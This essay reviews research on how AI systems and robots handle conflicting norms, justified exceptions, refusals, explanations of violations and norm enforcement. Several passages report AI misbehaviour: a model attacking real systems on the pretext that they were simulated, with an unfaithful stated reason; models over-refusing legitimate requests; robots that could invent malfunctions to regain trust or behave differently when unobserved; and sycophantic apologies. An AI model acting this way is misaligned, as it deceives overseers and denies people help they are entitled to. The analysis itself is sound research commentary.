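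A model's preferences between norms may also form a circle. For example, a model might put answering calls above privacy, privacy above finishing the lunch round on time, and finishing on time above answering calls. No ranking fits these preferences, so the robot's choice could depend on which two norms the prompt mentions first. Tang and colleagues raise this as a theoretical possibility.

Instructions given at different times can conflict. A user might ask for a summary of emails without the senders' names, and then ask who sent one of them. Similarly, a resident might ask not to be disturbed all afternoon and then call out at three o'clock. The call probably lifts the earlier request for the moment, but not for the rest of the afternoon. A model that simply obeys the latest instruction would wrongly treat the earlier request as cancelled.

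Abrams and colleagues tested models on short written scenes in which a robot must work out which object someone means. Someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably wants a clean one, whereas someone washing up wants a dirty one. Some scenes contained conflicting norms, such as removing a hazard and cleaning something dirty. Even the strongest models were inconsistent, sometimes between nearly identical scenes, and had particular trouble when norms were implicit or in conflict. However, most of the models were small or old by current standards.

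People didn't agree much about these conflicts either. In the two groups of conflict scenes, only 37 and 31 per cent of participants' answers picked just the expected object, compared with 49 to 59 per cent in scenes that depended only on whether things were clean. Abrams and colleagues had already limited the set to scenes in which the expected object was the most popular choice or tied for it. A model that gives an unexpected answer to a conflict scene may be agreeing with a large minority of people.

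Consistency is a fairer test because it doesn't require an agreed answer. An evaluator could describe the call from the bedroom fifty times, changing only the resident's name, the wording and the order of the norms. The evaluator could then compare every pair of norms to look for circular rankings, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the model is unreliable, the decisive norm in its answers would change from one run to the next even though the facts stayed the same.

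## Deciding when breaking a norm is justified

If a tray robot left a fallen resident on the floor because nobody had invited it in, it would be following the home's norm exactly, but the staff would think it incompetent. People expect anyone who knows a rule to know when it doesn't apply, even if nobody has written down the exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, give the example of a sign banning vehicles from a park. Hardly anyone would use the sign to keep out an ambulance or a wheelchair. But the wording doesn't clearly cover drones, which are not quite vehicles and can be just as disruptive. An agent that follows only the wording will be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

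The methods for resolving conflicts can apply an exception that somebody has already supplied, but they don't explain how people come up with a new one on the spot.

### Who may skip the queue

Awad and colleagues studied this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and about several people who wanted to skip it. The three settings included 25 cases in total. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his spoon, another wanted a second soda, and a third was diabetic and urgently needed sugar.

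Participants judged whether each person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated how much this would help or harm that person and the people in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The study could therefore compare three considerations: the purpose of the rule, the consequences of breaking it once, and the consequences if everyone felt free to break it.

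The researchers captured the rule's purpose by recording whether the person wanted the main service, such as buying food at the deli. A customer who needs a clean spoon isn't competing with the others in line for food. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a version of the study with a fourth queue, in a classroom, and also treats having already waited once as part of the queue's function.

The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees from case to case, and no simple rule explained their answers. People applying only "no cutting" would have rejected every case, and people adding "unless you don't want the main service" would still have rejected the diabetic. Approval fell as the expected harm to those waiting rose, but the benefit to the person cutting had no clear effect. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most closely related to approval.

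That is only a correlation, and the same people gave both answers, so some may have predicted bad results because they already disapproved. The ratings are still useful for prediction. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues report that a model using the place, the reason and the ratings predicted 79 per cent of individual answers, the same share as a standard machine-learning method.

### "What if everyone did that?"

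Psychologists call this kind of reasoning universalization. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents it as an addition to asking whether an act causes harm or breaks a rule. The question is what would happen if everyone *felt at liberty* to do the same. If the question were what would happen if everyone actually did the same, becoming a dentist would be wrong, because a society of only dentists would collapse.

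In the 2020 study, researchers told participants how many people in a fishing village would have to use a new kind of hook to destroy the fish population, and participants judged villagers who used it. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied whether people work out such results without being told. They showed participants clips of a video game in which eight players queue to collect water and one leaves the line to get it sooner. The clips used 39 maps with different obstacles and water sources. 49 people judged whether leaving the line was acceptable, and another 50 estimated what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. A computer simulation also calculated that outcome by sending every player straight for the water.

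On one map, a narrow path leads to the only well, and players enter the path two at a time. One player slips in behind a pair. Participants judged this wrong, even though it makes the group better off overall and harms the others only slightly. If everyone had headed straight for the well, all of them would have done badly.

A statistical model that combined universalization with total welfare, harm and inequality correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements, compared with 0.84 without universalization. Universalization therefore improved the prediction, but the other three factors predicted most of the pattern without it. On its own, total welfare predicted the judgements slightly better (0.73) than universalization did (0.65). Of the participants, 64 per cent appeared to use universalization and 51 per cent total welfare, and none condemned every departure from the line.

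People are also imperfect at imagining what everyone would do. Kwon and colleagues found that estimates for the same map changed with how well things had gone for the one player who left the line. *How do People Universalize?* follows up by comparing models of how thoroughly people simulate what everyone would do.

### Exceptions that the people affected would accept

On a contractualist account, an exception is fair if the people it affects would agree to it. Taking a colleague's coffee is normally theft, but it may be fine if the colleague would consent, knowing that they too will probably run out one day.

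In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues build a general theory of moral thinking on this idea. They start from bargaining theory, in which rational people choose an arrangement that leaves each of them better off than no agreement would. The Nash bargaining solution, a common prediction of what people will choose, is the arrangement that maximizes the *product* of their gains. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and would refuse. The product is largest when each gets five tokens, because $5 × $10 is 50. The total is only $15, but most people would probably find this split fairer.

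This approach has a drawback for a care home. A resident who depends on the home for meals and medicine has very poor alternatives, and therefore a weak bargaining position. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little bargaining power still have basic rights. A builder would have to secure these rights separately.

Real negotiations also take time. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that people save time and effort by agreeing on a standard that covers many future cases, or by imagining a negotiation instead of holding one. On this view, a rule is a stored agreement that takes almost no effort to apply. Universalization takes more effort, and virtual bargaining, which means simulating what each particular person would say, takes even more.

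Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to choose among the same methods. In their formula, the agent picks the method m that maximizes

expected value of [Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N − C]

Here Δu₁ to Δu_N are the gains of the N people affected, compared with no cooperation, and C is the burden of using the method, including computing time and the trouble of asking people. For the napkins, the tray robot would follow the rule. Before entering a silent bedroom, it might imagine what the resident would want. If the home were considering cameras in the bedrooms, residents and staff should actually meet to discuss them.

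To use the formula, the builder has to choose an exchange rate between the product of people's gains and computing time, because the two have no common unit. The agent must also exclude arrangements that leave anyone worse off before applying it, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Some evidence suggests that people economize in this way. *Resource-rational moral judgment* proposes that people follow rules when little is at stake and reason more thoroughly when a lot is. It describes an experiment that raised the stakes in two dilemmas and reports results consistent with this prediction. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that how much people can compute doesn't by itself determine which method they use, since some have a standing preference for one kind of judgment.

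### A car behind a stopped van

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a stopped delivery van on a two-lane road with a solid line down the middle. Read literally, the line means the car must wait until the van moves, even if the van has broken down and won't move for hours.

The car first has to find out why the van has stopped. If it is waiting at a red light or letting a child cross, the car has no reason to make an exception. If it has broken down, the car can consider what the line is for. Such lines keep drivers out of the oncoming lane where overtaking is dangerous, often because they can't see far enough ahead. Crossing at a blind bend would defeat that purpose, but crossing on a straight, empty stretch might not.

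Whether the car can cross safely depends on how much empty road it can see. Suppose it needs 40 metres to get past the van and drives at 5 metres per second. It will spend eight seconds on the wrong side, and in that time an oncoming car at 20 metres per second covers 160 metres. The self-driving car therefore has to see at least 200 metres of empty road, plus a safety margin. If it can see only 120 metres, it should wait, even if its passenger is very late.

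The car should next ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The answer depends on how it describes its situation. Traffic would keep moving if every driver passed broken-down vehicles when the road was visibly clear, but if every driver in a hurry crossed the line, some would overtake tractors on bends. An agent looking for an excuse can always find a description narrow enough to fit only itself. The car should instead describe the situation by the features that make crossing safe and necessary, which here do not include the passenger's appointment.

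The question is hypothetical for a human driver but close to a forecast for software, because every car with the same software will make the same decision. If 100,000 cars each pass one stopped vehicle a day and misjudge the gap once in 100,000 attempts, they will make about one dangerous misjudgement a day.

The line mainly protects oncoming drivers. They would probably accept the exception, since they may someday be stuck behind a van themselves, but not if it made them brake. Some traffic codes already allow drivers to cross a solid line in this situation, so a car built to follow its local code might not need to make its own exception.

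### Models that refuse to help people break bad rules

Current language models often fail to make such distinctions when they advise people. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) generated 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most, the rule did not deserve obedience or the user had a good reason to break it. For example, an authority had no right to impose the rule, or an employer applied it retroactively. In the control cases, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families and used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify the responses.

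The models helped with only 24.6 per cent of the requests about bad rules or justified exceptions, compared with 4.2 per cent of the control requests, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. They seem to have often noticed the problem with the rule. A classifier found that they discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5 per cent of the cases where breaking it was defensible, although human reviewers thought the classifier overcounted such discussion. GPT-5.4 helped about 10 per cent of the time whether or not it reasoned for longer.

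The 75.4 per cent probably overstates how many of these responses were mistakes. Every user asked for a way round the rule, so a model that suggested an appeal instead counted as not helping, even where an appeal was the best option. An automated check also found that 57.4 per cent of the requests about bad rules called for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models failed to help with 59.6 per cent of the other requests about bad rules. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases where the injustice was obvious, so a sensible adviser should have found them easy.

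Grok-4 made the opposite error. It helped with 58.0 per cent of the requests about bad rules, the highest rate of any model, but also with 33.5 per cent of the control requests. It was more willing to help people break rules, good and bad alike. Claude and Gemini models were the best at telling bad rules from good ones, though none did this well. Developers have since released newer models.

Lazar blames training, not a lack of ability. On this view, developers train models to obey the rules that apply to models, and the models then insist that users obey whatever rules apply to users. An AI assistant trained this way in a care home might refuse to tell a resident how to get into the garden after six, even though the staff lock the door only out of habit.

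### Robots that reject orders

Sometimes following an order would break a norm. A visitor might tell the tray robot to open the door of a resident who has asked to be left alone. Briggs and Scheutz, in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, describe an early mechanism that let a robot reject an instruction and explain why, and demonstrate it in a simple exchange with a person. According to The Next Web's *These defiant robots are learning to reject human orders* (2015), the idea comes from the "felicity conditions" people check before following an order, such as the context, whether they are able to do it and whether they can trust the person giving it.

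The robot can open the door, but it should refuse because the visitor has no authority to override the resident's wishes. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs agrees with a comparison to soldiers, who have to follow orders but also use their judgement when an order seems illegal. Briggs, Williams and colleagues later argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that robots that understand language must be able to reject commands that violate norms and could harm people.

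A robot with this ability no longer does whatever its user says, and it won't break a norm merely because somebody tells it to. It can still break a norm when someone entitled to waive it does so, which means its behaviour depends on whom the builder recognises as having that right.

### Whether an agent may grant itself an exception

One side of this dispute holds that an agent without the discretion to break norms is harmful and incompetent. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* argues that norms describe acceptable conduct only in general terms, so a responsible agent must break them when blind obedience would make things worse. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, criticise designs that simply remove forbidden actions from an agent's options or give it rules to obey. They want agents that can reason about norms and so can justify breaking them as well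 as following them.

The other side worries about what the agent will count as a justification. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated, in effect granting itself an exception. Other people can also supply the justification. While preparing the study of blind refusal, Lazar asked two coding agents to find forum posts by people who wanted to get round unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Claude hesitated, explained its concerns and was reassured by Lazar's answers. Claude's response was better given that Lazar was an honest researcher, but someone dishonest could have given the same answers.

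Justified exceptions may also be rare, in which case even a small error rate is serious. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests to get around a rule were justified (an invented figure), the average model in the study would help with about 25 of those and 38 of the other 900, so most of its help would go to people evading sound rules. Grok-4 would help with 58 justified requests and about 300 unjustified ones.

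These figures suggest that an agent should have little discretion where unjustified requests are common and mistakes are serious. They don't support refusing every request, because wrongly refusing one can do far more harm than wrongly granting one. The resident on the floor may die if the robot stays out, whereas a robot that enters by mistake embarrasses somebody.

### Four compromises

Builders can give an agent some flexibility without letting it decide everything alone. The table shows how four arrangements would handle the case of the resident who calls for help and then falls silent, and the case of the car behind the van.

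| Arrangement | Silent resident | Broken-down van | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Call a nurse | Ask a remote operator | Nobody answers, or people approve without looking |
| Pre-approved exceptions | Enter if a knock gets no reply | Pass if 200 metres and a safety margin are clear | Nobody foresaw the case, or somebody fakes the conditions |
| Reversible acts only | Open the door slightly and call out | Edge out to look, then pull back | The first step may already do harm |
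| Report afterwards | Go in, then tell the staff | Pass, then send in the recording | The report comes too late for this case |

Asking is the best default when waiting is safe, as it usually is for the car. For the resident, asking works only if there is a time limit after which the robot may act. The robot also has to ask the right person. A resident can waive their own privacy but not a neighbour's. The manager can suspend the napkin rule but shouldn't be able to waive a resident's privacy for convenience. Nobody should be the only one to approve an exception that benefits them at another person's expense.

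Pre-approved exceptions are fast and predictable, and they work best when the robot can check the conditions itself, such as whether anyone answers a knock. A visitor's claim that the resident's daughter has given permission is hard for the robot to check, so it shouldn't be enough for the robot to open the door.

Limiting the agent to reversible acts keeps most mistakes small, but some acts are only partly reversible. The robot can close the door again, but it can't undo having seen the resident undressed. It should therefore call through the door before opening it, and open it a little before going in.

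Reporting a violation afterwards doesn't prevent harm in that case, but it lets people correct the agent and sometimes the rule. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose sorting violations by type after the system detects them. Some forms of disobedience would be sanctioned but also recorded as a sign that the norm may need reform, while disruption by trolls would only be sanctioned. If the robot keeps reporting that it has entered the same bedroom after an unanswered knock, the home may need to change the rule for that room instead of making the robot stricter.

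For the silent resident, a builder could combine all four. The robot calls a nurse, knocks and waits a short time. If nobody comes, it opens the door a little. It goes in only if it sees or hears something wrong or still gets no reply, and it reports the entry at once. The robot doesn't need this procedure when a visitor with a moving story asks about a resident's health, because only the resident can authorise that exception.

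## Explaining a violation and answering blame

A robot that reports its entry to the staff may still have to explain itself to the resident. If the silent resident was only asleep and wakes to find a robot beside the bed, they will probably complain, ask why it came in and perhaps expect an apology. Among people, a violation often leads to criticism, then an explanation from the offender, then some attempt at repair. Malle and Scheutz count such communication as part of moral competence because people use it to regulate one another's behaviour. Voiklis and Malle write in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* that this regulation pushes people to keep their moral judgements fair and based on evidence. The offender often has evidence that nobody else has, such as what they heard before they opened the door.

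### Four answers to one complaint

An explanation gives the reason or cause of an act, good or bad. A justification defends the act as right, given the norms. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies some or all of the blame, while someone who apologises accepts the blame. The table shows how the robot might use each one after entering a bedroom without waiting for a reply.

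| Answer | What the robot might say | What would discredit it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "I didn't wait because I was behind with the lunches." | It was on time |
| Justification | "I didn't wait because I heard you fall, and you might have been hurt." | There was no sound of a fall |
| Excuse | "I mistook a voice on your radio for your answer." | The radio was off |
| Apology | "I should have waited. I'm sorry, and next time I will." | It does the same thing tomorrow |

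According to Malle and Scheutz, people expect an offender to justify an intentional violation with reasons and to excuse an unintentional one by explaining what caused it. In one of their examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75 per cent of people consider this intentional. The act looks like deliberate theft with a reason behind it if they learn that Sharon was homeless and needed a shirt, but like an accident if they learn that Sharon forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room. People also ask what the offender could have done to prevent an accident, so a robot that blames the radio should be ready to explain why it didn't knock again.

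### Whether people blame robots differently

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 participants judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the human for not doing so. They blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, although they generally considered the sacrifice permissible.

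In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) ran a closely matched experiment in Japan and then a variant in Japan and the United States. In the story, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train with four miners on board. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill another miner. The 503 Japanese participants in the first experiment said whether switching was permissible, learned what the agent had done, and rated how much blame it deserved on a slider. In both countries, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene.

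Some participants refused to judge the robot, for example because it was "just a robot" or because they blamed its designers. In the Japanese experiment, 16.3 per cent of those who read about a robot responded this way, compared with an average of 32.0 per cent in three earlier American studies. Some care home residents are therefore likely to want an answer from a person, however well the robot explains itself.

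The extra blame for reluctant robots may arise because people can more easily imagine, and so justify, a human's hesitation. *AI in the Sky* (2019), a study of military drones by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, supports this. It described a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent deciding whether to launch a strike on terrorists that would endanger a child. For each agent, more than 80 per cent of the participants whose answers the researchers compared thought it should launch. But people blamed the human far more for cancelling than for launching, and the artificial agents about equally for both, according to a summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. The researchers suggest that people less readily see machines as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that could justify their choices.

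Other results suggest that people don't simply want machines to save the most lives. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants blamed an AI more than a human for intervening in the trolley case, but not for pushing someone off a footbridge. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Yet in three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), blame depended on who had violated a norm, not on whether the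 violator was a machine. The more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

Most of this evidence comes from short stories about life and death, so we can infer little from it about minor matters such as napkins. But it suggests that "I stayed outside because nobody had invited me in" would be a poor defence if the silent resident turned out to be seriously hurt.

### Which answers restore trust

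Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had participants follow a virtual human or robot partner through a simulated military mission. The partner was supposed to warn participants of danger, but they ran into a hazard without warning. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored trust in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while the second restored trust only in its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

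So a justification did not work better than an admission of error here. The two acts also differed, since knowingly leading someone into danger is arguably worse than overlooking a threat. Still, the result reveals a bad incentive, because a tray robot that barges in to save time may regain more trust by blaming its microphone than by telling the truth. A builder who trained the robot on residents' satisfaction with its answers could inadvertently teach it to invent malfunctions.

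Appealing to a norm may do little to increase trust in a robot. In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot explained morally ambiguous acts as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the type of explanation had no significant effect. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for restricting someone's liberty if it said that doing so was normal, but they didn't trust it more. The explanation also has to be plausible for a robot. Vonasch reports a 2026 experiment in which a robot offered people a cookie together with $2 and explained that it had been eating cookies with friends. People found this implausible, suspected hidden risks or bad intentions, and trusted the robot less.

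Evidence on apologies is mixed. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites a finding that, after failures of competence, apologies that accept fault restore more trust than apologies that blame outside causes, but *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* notes that accepting responsibility does not always help. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, suggest that the effect may depend on whether people think the robot can have feelings or intentions. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its human partner down and then apologised, denied fault, explained, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation restored trust best, so acting to make up for a failure may be safer than relying on words.

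For chatbots, the right tone seems to depend on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which a competent tone led people to credit a chatbot with more moral agency when the consequences were severe. Zhang, one of the researchers, says a warmer tone may help when little is at stake, but people may expect clear reasons and some accountability when a chatbot recommends harming one person to save more people.

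### Why conforming is not enough

A robot can regain trust without deserving it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to be a proper target of blame. It can't be necessary, because people are blamed for failing to conform. A nurse who forgets to knock is still a responsible colleague if they can recognise the mistake and respond to it. Conforming isn't sufficient either, because the act also has to come from the agent in the right way, so a robot programmed to pause at every door deserves no praise for pausing.

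On this account, commitment to the norm is what matters. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that committed people are prepared to criticise themselves or accept criticism when they fall short, and to try to do better. A committed agent can therefore still fail, and responding to criticism is part of what distinguishes it from an agent that was never committed.

Since nobody can yet reliably read a model's beliefs and intentions from its internals, Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test. A system is committed to a goal if, when its limits change, it still does as well as the new limits allow. The paper calls this ability meta-reflection. To test the tray robot, a builder could play loud music in the corridor so that the robot can't hear replies. A robot committed to giving residents a chance to refuse will wait longer or flick the light switch, while one that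 only has a habit of knocking will knock and go in. A system's commitment is stronger the more obstacles of this kind it overcomes.

The limit that caused a failure also affects how others should respond. In one of Fleig-Goldstein's examples, a driver misses a speed-limit sign. The lapse is excusable if another car was overtaking dangerously at that moment. If the driver was upset about work, it is forgivable but still deserves a ticket. A driver who misses signs because of drinking, and is caught twice more, should lose their licence. The right response depends mostly on whether the agent could reasonably have improved. AI systems fail in ways that people don't, so society will have to make new decisions about which of their failures to excuse.

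Criticism tests a system's commitment to a norm, and responding well includes rejecting criticism that is wrong. When a user told GPT-3, an early language model, that 3 + 3 is 7, it might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Some image generators showed the opposite failure. When asked for a room with no elephant, they drew an elephant, apologised when corrected, and drew another. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a single mistake of this kind is compatible with commitment, but that endless apologies without improvement count strongly against it.

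The test has two weaknesses. A builder has to know how well the robot *could* do under each new limit, which is much harder to establish for good manners than for arithmetic. And a robot whose only goal is to avoid complaints can pass by adapting cleverly. Fleig-Goldstein similarly accepts that a machine that recycles only to win people's trust, so as to mislead them later, still has a limited commitment to recycling. Passing therefore shows that the robot is persistent, but the builder has to test separately whether it behaves the same way unobserved.

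### Plausible reasons that did not drive the act

A language model is trained on many justifications and can produce a good one for almost anything. Its explanation is faithful only if the reason it gives influenced the act. Fleig-Goldstein makes a similar point about asking a robot what it is committed to, since a robot could claim to be committed to protecting people while being committed to harming them.

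An apology can mislead in the same way. Dog owners often take a guilty look as a sign that the dog knows it has misbehaved, but studies that Fleig-Goldstein cites found that dogs give this look when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong. Language models often use "You're right", "That's a great new point" and "I apologize for my earlier error" interchangeably to keep a conversation smooth.

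An unfaithful reason can still justify the act. Philosophers distinguish the reason that moved an agent from a reason that counts in favour of what it did. Suppose the robot went in because it was late, but the resident had called for help. The call makes the entry acceptable, so the resident may have no complaint about this visit. But "I came in because you called" would be false, and anyone who believed it would wrongly expect the robot to stay out tomorrow if nobody calls.

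Rerunning the situation can expose this. The table gives invented results for a robot that claims it entered because of the call. Each figure is the number of times it entered in 100 simulated visits.

| | Robot is late | Robot is on time |
|---|---|---|
| Resident calls | 92 | 12 |
| Nobody calls | 88 | 8 |

A call adds four entries per 100 visits, while being late adds 80. So the robot's stated reason explains very little of its behaviour, even though the call was real. Anthropic's reruns of Claude Mythos 5 similarly showed that the model's stated belief that everything was simulated was not the whole reason for its attack.

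### Records, consistency and change

A builder can have the robot record its reasons before it acts, so that it can't make up a better story after a complaint. Before opening a door uninvited, the robot would write to a log it can't edit, recording the time, what it had heard, which norms it expected to break and why. If the robot uses an explicit planner, the log can include the values the planner used to choose the act. If it uses a language model, the written reason may be a rationalisation, as Mythos 5's was, so the log also needs evidence from outside the model's reasoning, such as the sound at the door and how late the round was running. Recording outside bedrooms raises privacy problems, so the robot could delete the sound after a minute unless it enters the room.

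Staff can also compare the robot's answers across cases without running a simulation. If radios confuse it, it should make the same mistake in other rooms with radios, and as often on quiet days as on busy ones. If it cites the radio only when it is late, the excuse is probably false. The builder should keep the robot's wording consistent across incidents. Experiments in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that describing a robot as if it had a mind affected how much responsibility people assigned to it. Switching between "I decided" and "the system selected" could therefore shift blame even when the facts are the same.

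The most useful check is how the robot behaves after criticism. Malle and Scheutz point out that blaming a robot can regulate its behaviour only if the robot takes the blame into account in its next choice. Suppose the robot enters without waiting on 30 of every 100 visits, until one resident complains. If the rate then falls to 3 per 100 in that resident's room but stays at 29 elsewhere, the robot has learned which resident complains, but not that it should wait before entering. Staff should compare the rates across rooms and include visits when the robot has no sign that anyone is listening.

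They should check again after the robot's working memory has been cleared. Fleig-Goldstein looks only at what a deployed model can learn from its current context, and a correction stored only there is lost when the context is cleared. To keep the correction, the builder has to save it as an explicit norm or train it into the weights. Someone should first confirm that the criticism was fair, because the robot shouldn't give up knocking whenever an impatient visitor objects. If the robot keeps apologising to residents but still walks in without knocking, the staff should take it off bedroom rounds until someone fixes it.

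## Deciding whether AI systems should enforce norms

Suppose the tray robot sees a new assistant walk into a bedroom without knocking. A human colleague might say something, or at least mention it over tea. Whether the robot should do either is a separate question from whether the robot itself knocks. The same question arises, with more at stake, for AI agents that buy, sell and hire.

### The case for enforcement

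The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI agents should take part in third-party punishment. People follow laws and norms partly because others refuse to deal with those who don't. If AI agents replace many of the people who would refuse, and deal with business partners regardless of how they behave, violators will have less to lose and more people will break the rules.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A caterer supplies 20 care homes and makes a profit of £1,000 a year from each. It could save £6,000 a year by illegally underpaying its staff, but half of the managers would drop it, so it would lose £10,000. Suppose AI agents that consider only price and quality take over buying for some of the homes. If they take over seven, the caterer's expected loss from underpaying is still £6,500. If they take over nine, the expected loss falls to £5,500, less than the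 £6,000 saved, so underpaying becomes profitable. The damage could therefore come suddenly, after a long period in which the agents seemed harmless. And if the caterer uses some of its savings to cut prices, the agents will give it more business.

Each step of the argument is plausible, but none is certain. Some people, like a minority in the traffic-light experiment, would comply whatever others did. Agents need not be indifferent either, since a retailer can tell its agent to avoid law-breakers. But language models planning everyday tasks mostly overlooked norms that nobody had mentioned, so an agent told to find the cheapest caterer may never check what the caterer pays its workers. The essay reports no experiment in which people behaved worse after AI agents replaced some of their partners.

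### Whether banks, platforms and courts could fill the gap

Banks already have to refuse services to people engaged in crime, and the essay suggests that the law could require something similar of AI agents. A payment company could cut the caterer off from all 20 homes at once. Such a cutoff suits serious violations that leave records. It is far too harsh for minor ones, such as the caterer's drivers being rude to residents, which a bank wouldn't know about anyway.

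Platforms can spread disapproval through ratings and exclude sellers with bad ones, but ratings contain only what customers notice and report. If agents do the buying and report only late deliveries, the ratings will contain no information about wages.

Courts are slow and expensive. The essay also cites the economist Kaushik Basu's point that formal enforcement depends on voluntary cooperation, because police must be willing to make arrests and officials must be willing to obey rulings. Formal enforcement could probably replace much of the lost pressure against serious lawbreaking, but little of the pressure behind everyday norms.

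### An agent that learns whom to punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn what their group punishes and then join in. Each agent can see all the group's sanctions and uses them to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in a given scene. An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for punishing when it doesn't. The researchers therefore built in the motive to punish with the group, but the agents learned which behavior to punish from the sanctions they saw.

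The experiments used two games. In one, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field. The group does best if it agrees on one colour, but half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green, and planting takes time away from eating. In the other game, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents take on the colour of their latest work and turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders easy to spot. Agents can zap one another with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

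The comparison agents used the same learning method and could zap, but had no classifier or bonus. Across 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average, even after subtracting losses from punishment. The gain came from how they used punishment, since they punished no less than the comparison groups. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed beat the comparison agents, but earned less than agents with access to every sanction.

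These were favourable conditions for enforcement. Every agent in the group had the same motive to punish, a visible colour marked offenders, and no people took part.

### How enforcement can lock in a bad norm

The same mechanism can preserve a norm that nobody wants. Some groups in the berry game settled on planting blue, although no agent preferred blue. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the group keeps doing it.

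Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's earnings rose early and then fell. This is possibly because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and loses the ability to recognize it. But a classifier that has stopped learning cannot adapt when the group's norms change. Suppose the staff of a care home always serve one resident last. Robots built this way might rebuke an assistant who served that resident first, and keep doing so after the staff had dropped the custom. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

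*The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which sanctions work better. A group needs some roles that pay badly, and each member usually picks whichever role has paid best so far. Members then reward or fine one another according to a shared table of rules, such as "Farmers ought to encourage Hunters". A search procedure changes the table at random and keeps the changes that raise the group's average payoff, minus a deduction for each extra rule. Under the resulting rules, members paid others to take on the roles the group needed, and these groups earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic individuals.

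Members of these groups had no choice about sanctioning, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would sanction others. It does help to explain the blue berries, because sanctions can push individuals into any behaviour, as Yaman and colleagues point out. Their groups did well because the search discarded rules that hurt the group, and the berry game had no such step. A builder who gives a robot a motive to punish therefore also needs a way for people to reject a bad norm.

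### What groups of language models do

Language models have behavioural tendencies of their own. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

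| Players | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
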